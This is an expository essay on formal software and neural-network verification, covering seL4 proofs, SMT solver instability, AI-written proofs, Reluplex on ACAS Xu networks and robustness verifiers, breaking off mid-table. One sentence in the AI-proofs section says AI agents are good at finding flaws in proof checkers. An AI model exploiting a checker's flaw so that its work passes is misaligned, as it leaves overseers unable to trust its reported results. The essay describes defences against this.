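Suppose there are 40 other programs. We can show in two steps that they cannot write to the log. First, each of the 40 holds a capability for the filter but not for the file system, so all its requests to the file system must go through the filter. An engineer can check this from the list of capabilities without reading any of the programs, and the kernel's integrity theorem guarantees that no program can bypass this restriction. Second, the filter never passes on a request to write to the log, as we can see from its two cases. So the only requests to write to the log that reach the file system come from the logging program.

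The argument still requires the file system to write only to the file named in the request, and to have no second name for the log that the filter would let through. But it doesn't depend on what is inside the 40 programs, so programmers can rewrite them completely without anyone having to redo any step of it. Changing one bit can still change everything one of these programs does, as Dijkstra observed, but that no longer matters for this property. Klein suggested a related design for autonomous vehicles, in which a simple, well-verified controller takes over from a complex one when something goes wrong.

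*seL4 Enforces Integrity*, which presents the integrity proof, recommends the theorem for this kind of use, because limiting what each program can write lets proofs about separate programs be combined. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, takes the idea furthest. Heiser reports that most components of a typical LionsOS system have fewer than 500 lines of code. The driver for one Ethernet controller has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux version. Initial trials suggest that automatic tools can verify components of this size one at a time, and Heiser expects LionsOS to be comprehensively verified in 2027.

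### Designing the kernel for proof

seL4's developers kept out of the kernel not only device drivers, file systems and networking but also decisions about memory. The kernel hands all free memory to the first program that starts, and that program decides who gets it. When the kernel needs memory for its own records, the program asking for the service has to supply it. The proof therefore only has to show that the mechanism for handing over memory works, and not that anyone uses it wisely.

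Other design choices made the remaining code easier to reason about. Most operations have two phases. The first checks the request and changes nothing, so it cannot break an invariant. The second carries out the request and never fails, so the kernel never has to undo a half-finished operation. The kernel also keeps interrupts switched off most of the time, because otherwise the proof would have to allow for other code running between any two instructions. Long operations check for waiting interrupts at a few chosen places.

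The programmers also gave up some features of C, such as `goto` jumps and taking the address of a local variable. Without such addresses, no pointer can alter a local variable, and the proof can rely on that throughout.

The team first wrote the kernel as a prototype in Haskell, which makes a function's side effects explicit, and a tool translated the prototype into the executable specification. Programmers could run the prototype and proof engineers could reason about it, so both groups worked on the same design. The first refinement led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half fixed errors and the rest made the proof easier. In the interview, Klein used someone else's term, "post-mortem verification", for verifying a system after it is finished, and asked what one could do about a serious problem found at that stage.

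The collaboration continued after the first proof. CSIRO's *In Lockstep* describes proof engineers crossing the office to ask kernel programmers what a piece of code means, proposing invariants, and negotiating changes. In one example it gives, a proof engineer facing a deadline had no time to verify some debugging code, so a colleague agreed to hide it from the verified build. The verified kernel can therefore have fewer features than the one people might otherwise run.

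The errors found in the C code support Dijkstra's premise about small changes. Testing and early use had revealed 16, and the proof revealed another 144. Most were typing mistakes, misreadings of the specification, or failures to update every relevant place in the code. In one case, the ARM interrupt controller returned 0xFF when no interrupt was active, but one line checked for zero instead. Many of these errors could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

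### The cost of the proof and of changing it

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the correctness proof took 20.5. About nine of those went into reusable tools and libraries, and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. The proof had 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the project, calculated that it would fill 3,500 printed pages. The proof has since grown to well over a million lines as the group and others have extended it to more properties, features and processors. Klein and colleagues estimated that a new kernel of this kind, built and proved with the same methods, would take eight person-years, about twice the effort of an ordinary kernel with no proof.

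The developers' records of later changes show that proving a modified kernel was usually easier than proving the original. They are the best available answer to De Millo and colleagues, who saw no reason why it should be. For small, local edits, the work of repairing the proof was roughly proportional to the size of the edit. A new operation that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to prove. Larger features that interacted with the rest of the kernel, such as interrupts and address spaces, took much more work. They increased the Haskell code by 37%, modified another 12%, and took one and a half to two person-years to prove, about a third of the effort the team had spent on verification until then.

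One change fits the critics' description. To make a common pattern of request and reply faster, the developers added a capability that a program can use only once, to reply to a message. The kernel creates it in the middle of sending a message and deletes it straight after use. The change affected less than 5% of the code. But the existing proof relied on the kernel creating and deleting capabilities only under controlled conditions. The kernel now had to do so in many new places, where some of those conditions were false. Repairing the proof took about one person-year, or 17% of the original effort.

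So a small edit can still have a disproportionate effect on a proof, depending on how many contracts and invariants it breaks. An engineer who knows the invariants can often judge this in advance, but not from discontinuity in the program's text. De Millo and colleagues were right that some edits disrupt proofs about distant parts of a program, but wrong to treat this as normal.

### What the proof assumes

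The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler translates C correctly. A separate automatic tool now removes that assumption by proving, for a given build, that the machine code matches the C code. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts still assumed to be correct on processors that the tool supports: the handwritten assembly, the code that starts the kernel and the handling of the processor's caches. People have reviewed these parts carefully, but they may still contain faults.

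The proofs also assume that the hardware works as specified. An attacker can sometimes break this assumption with Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells, and then none of the theorems apply. The proofs also don't rule out timing leaks, in which the time an operation takes reveals information about one program to another.

The proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core. With several cores, different parts of the kernel could run at the same time and change data that other parts are using, which is much harder to reason about. Proof engineers are working on a version that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core.

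Proofs also lag behind features. In 2018, researchers described a version of seL4 that limits how much processor time each task may use. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains and extends the proofs, announced only in June 2026 that it had proved this version correct, and only for RISC-V processors. For the standard kernel on 64-bit Arm, the company finished the proof of functional correctness in 2024, of integrity in 2025 and of confidentiality in August 2026.

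### When the prover is the discontinuous part

For seL4, people wrote most of the proof steps and a computer checked them. In many newer projects, people write only the contracts and leave the steps to an SMT solver, an automatic prover for formulas that combine logic with arithmetic and similar theories. This saves a lot of work, but it brings back sensitivity to small changes, this time in the solver's search for a proof.

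In *Mariposa*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) took formulas from large verified systems, renamed symbols, shuffled the order of the assumptions and changed the solver's random seed. None of these changes can affect whether a formula is true, but the solver now failed to prove some formulas within the time limit that it had proved before. The solver uses rules of thumb to search an enormous space of possible steps, and a different name or order can change which steps it tries. Renaming a variable may therefore cause the proof of an untouched function to fail.

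The solver remains sound despite these failures, because it gives up on true statements rather than accepting false ones. But contracts don't prevent these failures, because a contract guarantees only that a proof of the unchanged function still exists, not that the solver will find it again. In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification* (2024), Zhou and colleagues traced much of the problem to the many irrelevant facts that verification tools include in each formula, and stabilised many proofs by removing them. Smaller contracts with fewer assumptions should help for the same reason.

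### How far AI has cut the labour

In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* showed two general-purpose models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, attempting a theorem from seL4 that humans had proved in three steps. The models misused a specialised proof command and cited lemmas that don't exist. Within months, AI was producing proofs on a scale no human team had attempted.

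Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and Theorem, a verification firm, used its model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs and watch for crashes. Such a test covers only the inputs it tries, as Dijkstra complained. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for each of 239 such tests that the compiled program ends normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume a model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. The work took a few weeks, and some other targets remained unproved.

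The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines for each test. That is more than three times the length of the original seL4 proof, for a much weaker property, which a library could satisfy by returning the wrong answer every time without crashing. Line counts are therefore a poor way to compare the two achievements, though it is still striking that the newer proofs took weeks and seL4's took years. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes a proof with a more demanding specification. It reports that AI agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of Signal, the encrypted messaging service, down to the machine instructions. Length alone is clearly no longer the obstacle it was when the seL4 proof was among the largest formal proofs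 ever written.

Nobody will read 180 million lines, so we have to trust the program that checks them. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof. That is right only if the checker is sound, and AI agents have turned out to be good at finding flaws in checkers. De Moura (2026) describes how Lean's developers responded in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. (A kernel here is the core of a proof checker, not of an operating system.) Under close human supervision, Claude wrote a new checker and proved that it cannot accept a proof of a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Lean's original checker verified that proof. Users can now run a proof through several independent checkers, and an invalid proof would have to pass all of them to be accepted.

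The 2025 benchmark *Local Success Does Not Compose* tests whether language models can write contracts for 300 programs, each made of several functions that call one another, so that an automatic verifier can prove the whole program. Models that did well on single functions did far worse on these programs. A contract can be true of its function and still be useless to the caller, because it guarantees too little or assumes too much. If h returns a sorted list but its contract guarantees only a list of the right length, the proof about h succeeds, but the proof about a function g that calls h and relies on the order fails. The models in that test are now well out of date, and the library and Signal proofs show that AI can deal with programs of many interacting parts. Those proofs don't show that AI chooses good contracts, because a prover given enough time can also succeed by working through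 the machine code in enormous detail. Proofs of that kind may take a lot of work to repair when the code changes.

People still have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs take less effort, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and the choice of abstractions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the figures for seL4 fit their argument. The abstract specification took four person-months to write, less than 2% of the effort spent on the correctness proof, and the first refinement led to about 300 changes to the specification.

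## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks: proof by cases

The seL4 developers could write contracts because they knew what each function was for. Nobody knows what an individual ReLU in a trained network is for, because training sets all the weights together, so a verifier has to analyze the whole network. Until 2017, dedicated tools could do this only for very small networks, such as those with 10 to 20 units in a single layer. Then a group at Stanford proved properties of networks that generate collision-avoidance advice for drones, each with 300 ReLUs.

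### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance, weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of false alarms, and stored the results in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table takes up more than 2 GB, a worrying amount for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table's advice in less than 3 MB.

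There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network has five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder, in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the drone's own heading, in radians anticlockwise
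- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's, also in radians anticlockwise
- v_own, the drone's speed, in feet per second
- v_int, the intruder's speed, in feet per second

Each of the five outputs is the score for one piece of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" means the drone can carry on. The other four tell it to turn, at 1.5° per second for weak left and weak right, and at 3° per second for strong left and strong right. Each network has six layers between its inputs and outputs, with 300 ReLUs in total and about 13,000 weights.

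This was a favourable case for verification. The networks have only five inputs, each with a physical meaning, so an engineer can describe a situation such as "the intruder is straight ahead and coming closer" by limiting the values of a few inputs. The engineers could also compare the networks with the table.

Earlier versions of the system had been tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters. *Verification of Machine Learning Programs* (Katz, 2018) objects that such tests cover only finitely many inputs. A computer could run a network this small on far more inputs, such as all ten billion points of a grid with 100 values for each input. But as with the seven-point method for f, this would be a proof only if the network had a known Lipschitz constant small enough to cover the gaps between the points.

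### Two of the ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties. Property 3 says that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the drone, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". As inequalities, the situation is

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

and the requirement is that the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five. An angle of π, about 3.14, would mean that the aircraft are flying in exactly opposite directions.

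Because the inputs have units, we can also check how much the property tells us about safety. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover the remaining 1,800 feet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the drone's heading by less than 3° in that time. Property 3 therefore tests whether the advice is sensible, but proving it does little to show that the drone will avoid a collision. Showing that would require a proof about how the aircraft move as well as about the network.

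Property 8 concerns the network for a previous advice of "weak left" and 100 seconds until vertical separation is lost. The intruder is behind the drone, somewhat to its right, and flying in nearly the same direction:

0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200, 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200

With so much time left, the network should either repeat "weak left" or advise "clear of conflict", so one of those two must have the lowest score.

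### How Reluplex works

Reluplex proves a property by searching for an input that violates it and showing that none exists. For property 3, such an input would satisfy the inequalities above and give "clear of conflict" a score no higher than any of the other four.

As in the circuit with diodes, once we fix which ReLUs are on (passing their input through) and which are off (returning zero), only weighted sums remain. A violation is then a solution to a list of linear equations and inequalities. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, can usually determine quickly whether a solution exists.

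The earlier proof that f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1) never exceeds 1 worked in this way. Two ReLUs have four patterns of on and off, but one of them never occurs:

| relu(x) | relu(x − 1) | Inputs with this pattern | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x ≤ 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x, which is at most 1 |
| on | on | x ≥ 1 | x − (x − 1) = 1 |
| off | on | none, since x cannot be both at most 0 and at least 1 | |

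With 300 ReLUs, however, there are 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues found that solvers that list the patterns run into this exponential growth on all but very small networks.

Reluplex avoids most of the cases by first working out limits on each value. Suppose f(x) were greater than 1. Since relu(x) = f(x) + relu(x − 1), and no ReLU returns less than 0, relu(x) would also be greater than 1. The first ReLU would then be on, and x would be greater than 1. That would make x − 1 positive, so the second ReLU would be on too. But when both are on, f(x) is 1, which contradicts the assumption. This proves the property without splitting into cases.

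When limits alone don't settle the question, Reluplex guesses values and repairs them. It treats the input and the output of each ReLU as two separate variables, which may disagree for a while. Suppose we ask whether f can reach 0.5, starting from x = 0, where f is 0. Reluplex could proceed like this:

1. It sets the output of the network to 0.5.
2. The output is relu(x) minus relu(x − 1), so it raises the value recorded for relu(x) to 0.5.
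3. The first ReLU now has input 0 and output 0.5, which is wrong, so it raises the input, x, to 0.5.
4. The input of the second ReLU becomes −0.5. Its output is still 0, which is right, and everything agrees.

The answer is yes, at x = 0.5, again without splitting. *DeepSafe* (2017), which used Reluplex to check robustness, describes this approach as solving the linear constraints eagerly and the ReLUs lazily.

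If Reluplex has to repair the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into one case where that ReLU is on and one where it is off. Each case gives it new limits to reason from. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to determine all the others. Reluplex also tracks which splits caused a contradiction. If it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it can abandon the last three at once.

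Researchers still build on the method. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for instance, extends it to convolutional networks, a kind often used for images.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Nobody has found a way to avoid exponential growth on every network, and there is good reason to think nobody will. Katz and colleagues stated that it is NP-complete to decide, given a ReLU network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, whether some input satisfies all the constraints. The problem is in the class NP because, whenever the answer is yes, there is a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. A fast method for solving it would also yield a fast method for every other problem in NP, including many for which people have sought one for decades without success.

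The theorem is true, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that both halves of the original proof were flawed.

To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, Katz and colleagues translated a famous logic problem, 3-SAT, into networks. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose which letters are true so that every clause holds. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, this clause becomes

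1 − relu(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

which is 1 if at least one of a, b and 1 − c is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up the results, and with m clauses the sum is m exactly when they all hold.

However, the inputs of a network can also be fractions. If a, b and c are all ½, the three parts add up to 1½ and the clause counts as true. The same happens to every other clause of three parts. To exclude such values, Katz and colleagues calculated

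relu(ε − x) + relu(x − 1 + ε)

for each input x, where ε is a very small number, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. They believed that only values of x close to 0 or 1 would pass. In fact every x from 0 to 1 passes, and at x = ½ the result is simply 0. Setting all inputs to ½ would therefore "solve" any 3-SAT problem, even a contradictory one. Sälzer and Lange instead require

relu(½ − x) + relu(x − ½) − ½ = 0

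which holds only for x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues also repaired this half, slightly differently, in a longer version of their paper.

The other flaw concerned the short piece of evidence. Katz and colleagues proposed the input itself, since one can run the network on it and check the result. But an input is a list of real numbers, and they gave no reason why those numbers could always be written briefly. Sälzer and Lange instead use the pattern of which ReLUs are on and which are off. This takes one bit per ReLU and leaves only a linear problem, which a computer can solve quickly. An expanded version of their paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also supplies the missing limit on the length of the numbers.

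Sälzer and Lange's version of the proof shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. If the number of ReLUs is capped, the problem is no longer NP-hard, however many ordinary weighted sums the network contains. But it remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. They conclude that we are unlikely to find a useful class of networks that is always easy to verify.

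This result concerns the worst case. The hard networks in the proof encode logic puzzles and need at least one input for every letter in the puzzle, whereas an ACAS Xu network has only five inputs. With five inputs and one hidden layer, the number of patterns that occur grows only as the fifth power of the number of ReLUs, because most combinations of ReLU states are contradictory, like the fourth pattern of f. Networks with six layers can have far more patterns, so nobody could know in advance whether verifying ACAS Xu would be manageable.

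### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Katz and colleagues first tested Reluplex and five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds. None of the others answered more than three.

Some of the ten properties apply to many of the networks and others to only one, which made 171 checks in total. Reluplex proved the property in 130 of them, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in 5. The checks that finished took about ten days of computing altogether.

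Property 3 held for all 42 networks to which it applied. On average, each proof took 11 minutes and about 1,240 splits, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰. Other proofs were much slower. Proving Property 6, which requires one network to advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, took 50 hours.

Property 8 was false. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice was neither of the two allowed. The table gave different advice for that input, so this was an error in the network. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining.

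The other 35 counterexamples all concerned property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score of the five when the intruder is more than about 17 km away and much slower than the drone. Only one of the 36 networks satisfied this. The researchers later decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advice. They may well be right, but then the first attempt at a specification was wrong, even in a case where specifications are unusually easy to write. If engineers drop a requirement when the network fails it, the proofs of the remaining requirements are less impressive than they look.

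These proofs were also less reliable than those about seL4. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It regularly measured how much rounding error had built up and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

### The same properties today

Verification tools now handle these networks easily. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 186 checks, the original 171 and 15 more that apply the first four properties to every network. Three tools settled all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per check, proving the property in 139 and refuting it in 47. The 186 include the five on which Reluplex had run out of time. Each tool took at most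 six hours in total. Part of the improvement comes from hardware, since all three tools ran on graphics processors.

One of the three, Vibecheck, was written in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It agreed with the other two on every check, which is reassuring but is weaker evidence than a proof that the verifier is sound, particularly when the tools use similar techniques. Organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such simple test for a claim that none exists. Ladner and colleagues would like the competition to require proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean checks proofs in mathematics.

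Better tools still need proof by cases. A deliberately basic entrant called SuperSimple calculates limits on the network's values, a technique known as bound propagation, and never splits the problem into cases. It proved only 54 of the 139 true properties. The leading tools also calculate these limits, but split the problem when the limits are too loose.

### What happened to the discontinuity argument

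Parnas thought that software was hard to trust because, unlike a system of continuous functions, it could behave unexpectedly on inputs between the tested ones. An ACAS Xu network is a continuous function of its inputs. A ReLU switches between on and off when its input is zero, where both cases give the same output, so the output doesn't jump. Each network also has a Lipschitz constant, because it consists of finitely many linear pieces and one of them is the steepest.

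Continuity is little help here. The narrow spike that a hundred random tests would usually miss, relu(1 − 1000 × |x − 0.5|), is continuous, and it is itself a small ReLU network, since |x − 0.5| is relu(x − 0.5) + relu(0.5 − x). The proof needs cases because the slope can change wherever a ReLU switches, and we can infer little about one piece from the network's behavior on a distant one.

Katz and colleagues also tried to prove global robustness, a property closer to what a tester would need. They took two copies of a network, gave them inputs at most δ apart, and checked whether corresponding outputs could differ by more than ε. This covers all possible inputs at once but doubles the number of ReLUs, and they succeeded only on small networks. With Reluplex, this useful form of continuity was therefore harder to prove than the properties a tester might have wanted it for.

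Unlike the scores, the advice jumps where two scores tie, for example from "weak left" to "weak right". No design could remove these jumps, because any system that chooses from five options must switch somewhere unless it always chooses the same one. This is also true of the table and of a human pilot.

To handle this, researchers state properties as comparisons between the scores, which are continuous. A property can also allow several answers. Property 3 accepts any of the four turns, so the network may switch between left and right without violating it. Local robustness is stricter because it requires the advice to stay the same. Katz and colleagues tested it at five points of one network, letting each input change by up to δ. At three of the points, the advice never changed, even for δ = 0.1, the largest value they tried. At the other two, it could change for δ = 0.05 but not for δ =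 0.025. Such a failure may only mean that the point is near a place where the advice should change.

Near such places, rounding can also affect whether a counterexample is real. Ladner and colleagues describe inputs for which the verifier and the standard software for running networks calculate slightly different scores, so one finds a violation and the other doesn't. The competition's rules don't penalise a tool for reporting a counterexample that misses by no more than 0.0001, but such a counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

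Dijkstra's point about changes to the program also applies to networks, in a different form. The difficulty of a proof depends on a network's weights as well as the function it computes, so rewriting a network can make it harder to verify without changing that function. For instance, if a value z is always positive, a ReLU applied to it is always on and needs no splitting. But z also equals relu(z − c) − relu(c − z) + c for any number c, and if z can be above or below c, each of these two ReLUs can be on or off. The competition includes networks that a tool called ReluSplitter made harder in this general way, some of them from ACAS Xu.

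Retraining a network changes all its weights, which voids the old proof. Individual ReLUs have no contracts, so an engineer cannot keep part of the proof the way the seL4 developers could after a small edit. But the designers divided the system into 45 separate networks, so correcting the one that failed property 8 leaves the proofs about the other 44 intact. Only five of the ten properties apply to the corrected network, and at today's limit of 116 seconds each, checking them again takes less than ten minutes.

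## Image classifiers: proof by bounding the output

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, each meaningful on its own, while a network that labels photographs has thousands. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck", have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 inputs. Katz and colleagues could describe an intruder straight ahead by limiting a few inputs, but nobody can describe the photographs that show a cat that way. Researchers therefore needed another property to prove. They also needed a faster method, because Reluplex took hours on some networks with only 300 ReLUs.

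### Local robustness in place of a specification

The usual substitute is local robustness. Suppose a person has labelled a photograph c as a cat and the network agrees. The specification then requires the same answer for every image x close to c:

{ |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε for every i } r ← network(x) { r = cat }

Each xᵢ is one colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. Image files store these values in steps of 1/255, so ε = 2/255 lets each value move by up to two steps in either direction. That leaves five options per value and up to 5³⁰⁷² images, or about 10²¹⁴⁷.

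Even so, this property leaves out most of what people want from a classifier. An ACAS Xu property covers every encounter of a certain kind, but a proof about c doesn't apply to the next photograph the camera takes. An engineer could run the verifier on that photograph too, but a proof would show only that the answer is stable. Nobody has labelled the new photograph, so the answer could still be wrong. The property also leaves out the changes that matter most in practice. A passing cloud or a slight turn of the camera can change many values by far more than 2/255 while the photograph still shows a cat.

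To get closer to real changes, Ladner and colleagues describe a set of 100 test problems that covers the images a camera could take while it moves or turns slightly. The leading verifier settled 99 of them, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre and the turns about 0.00025 degrees.

Another approach uses a second network in place of the missing specification. This network generates an image of the view from a car with another vehicle at a given distance, and the verifier checks that the network being tested reads the right distance from the image. The combined network has only five inputs: the distance and four numbers that vary the scene. But the proof applies to real roads only if the generated images cover what a camera would see there, and nobody has proved that they do.

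### Adversarial examples

Researchers settled on local robustness because networks turned out to lack it. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found they could make a well-trained network mislabel a photograph by changing the image too slightly for people to notice. These altered images are called adversarial examples.

The scores in these networks are continuous functions of the image, so a small enough change cannot alter the answer unless two scores are tied. But "small enough" may be much smaller than "invisible", because thousands of tiny changes can add up. Suppose that, near some photograph, the lead of "cat" over "dog" is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values, and that every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. If we move each value by 2/255 in whichever direction hurts "cat", the lead falls by

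3,072 × 0.1 × 2/255 ≈ 2.4

If we choose the directions at random instead, most of the effects cancel and the lead typically changes by about 0.04. A tester who tried random changes would almost certainly miss the problem. Parnas thought continuous systems could not contain hidden surprises like this.

An attacker who can read the network's weights can use projected gradient descent, the standard attack. It computes from the weights which way to move each pixel value, takes a small step, moves any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest limit, and repeats. Many verifiers run an attack of this kind first, because a single adversarial example disproves the property.

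### Bounding f

To prove robustness, a verifier must show that "cat" scores higher than each of the other nine labels on every permitted image. A lower limit on each lead is enough if it is above zero, so the verifier doesn't have to compute the smallest lead exactly. Bound propagation computes such limits for the whole set of images at once.

Bound propagation can be done by hand for the function f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), whose true maximum is 1 for x from −1 to 2. The simplest form of the method gives each value an interval. Since relu(x) lies between 0 and 2, and relu(x − 1) between 0 and 1, f is at most 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is correct but loose, because the calculation treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same x. The first term reaches 2 only at x = 2, where the second is 1 rather than 0.

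Straight lines keep that record. Between −1 and 2, relu(x) never rises above the line that joins its two end points, which is (2/3)(x + 1). And relu(x − 1) never falls below α(x − 1), for any α from 0 to 1. Therefore

f(x) ≤ (2/3)(x + 1) − α(x − 1)

The right-hand side is a straight line, so it is largest at one of the ends, where it equals 2α (at x = −1) or 2 − α (at x = 2). With α = 0 or α = 1, the limit is 2, no better than with intervals. With α = 2/3, both ends give 4/3. No other α does better, because at x = 1 the right-hand side is 4/3 whatever α is.

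We can improve on 4/3 by splitting the range at x = 1. Below 1, the second ReLU is off, and relu(x) stays under the line (x + 1)/2, which is at most 1. Above 1, both ReLUs are on and f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The limit is now 1, the true maximum. The same split wouldn't help the intervals, which still give 2 − 0 = 2 for x between 1 and 2.

Branch and bound repeats this procedure. The verifier computes a limit for the whole problem and, if the limit is too loose to prove the property, splits the problem in two, usually by fixing one ReLU as on in one case and off in the other. It drops every case whose limit is tight enough to prove the property and splits the others again. Reluplex also split on ReLUs, but it ran the simplex method in each case. Computing limits takes little more than multiplication and addition, which a graphics processor can do for many cases at once.

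### How α,β-CROWN combines the steps

The leading verifier is α,β-CROWN, developed by a team based mainly at the University of Illinois. It starts from the formula for the output and replaces the last layer of ReLUs with lines, then the layer before it, and so on until the formula contains only the inputs. Because it carries a formula back through the network instead of carrying separate intervals forward, terms such as x and −(x − 1) can cancel.

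The α in the name stands for the slopes. Each ReLU that could be either on or off has one, and the verifier adjusts them with the same kind of gradient method used in training, while keeping the weights fixed. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a correct limit, so failing to find the best slopes makes the limit looser but doesn't affect soundness.

The β handles the splits. In f, the second ReLU is off exactly when x ≤ 1. In a deep network, such a condition concerns a value in a middle layer, and the verifier can't easily work out which images satisfy it. It therefore leaves the set of images alone and adds a term to the formula. When the second ReLU is off, f(x) is at most (2/3)(x + 1). Over the full range this limit reaches 2, at x = 2, which is outside the case. Inside the case, 1 − x is never negative, so we can add β(1 − x) for any β ≥ 0 and still have a correct upper limit. With β = 2/3, the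 sum is 4/3 for every x, so the limit for this case falls from 2 to 4/3 even though we haven't restricted x.

To get the true value of 1, the verifier still has to use the condition x ≤ 1 a second time, to draw a lower line over relu(x). Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the team had just added a way of tightening the limits inside the network after each split, which more than halved the running time on some controller problems.

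The verifier also uses results from the cases it has finished. If it has ruled out every counterexample in which two particular ReLUs are both on, it can add that fact as an inequality to the remaining cases. For small networks, it can pass the problem to a general-purpose solver.

### What is lost between layers

The seL4 developers could prove their kernel correct one function at a time because each function had a contract. Layers seem like the natural parts of a neural network, and a Lipschitz constant K seems like a good contract for a layer. These contracts are easy to combine because multiplying the layers' constants gives a Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

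In f, the first layer computes relu(x) and relu(x − 1). When x moves by d, neither output moves by more than d, so K = 1 for this layer. The second layer subtracts one output from the other. The first layer's contract allows them to move by d in opposite directions, so K = 2 for the second layer. The product of the two constants is 2, but the true constant of f is 1, because the two ReLUs never move in opposite directions.

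Suppose we chain 20 copies of f, feeding each one's output into the next. Since f leaves every number between 0 and 1 unchanged, the chain computes exactly what f does, and its true constant is still 1. But the product of the contracts is 2²⁰, or about a million. If the input moves by 2/255, the combined contract allows the output to move by more than 8,000.

Each of these contracts is true and the combined proof is sound, but the proof is useless because the contracts guarantee too little. In an ordinary program, a programmer can strengthen such a contract because they know what the function is for. A stronger contract for a layer would have to state how its values vary together, and nobody knows how to describe this for a trained layer in a form much shorter than the weights.

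Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN lose less precision because they carry one formula through the whole network, but this leaves the proof with no independent parts that an engineer could keep after retraining. They still lose some precision at every ReLU that could be on or off. When ε is very small, there are few of these ReLUs and the limits are nearly exact. As ε grows, more ReLUs become undecided, and the verifier needs more splits to recover the lost precision.

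### What verifiers can settle

The annual competition VNN-COMP shows what these methods can do. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits for one set of problems normally total at most six hours. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal price. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and no answer scores zero. When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce a valid counterexample. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each set receives 100.

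In 2025, α,β-CROWN won with 1,567 of a possible 1,600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430 and PyRAT with 1,228. It settled 2,575 problems, including every problem in at least ten of the 16 main sets. It settled only 64.5% of the problems on CIFAR-100, which has photographs like CIFAR-10's but in 100 classes.

In July 2026 there were 24 main sets with 3,373 problems. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN settled 94% of them, Vibecheck 92% and PyRAT 79%. SuperSimple, the basic tool that never splits, settled 46%, mostly by finding counterexamples. It managed 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. These are some of the winner's results:

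| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
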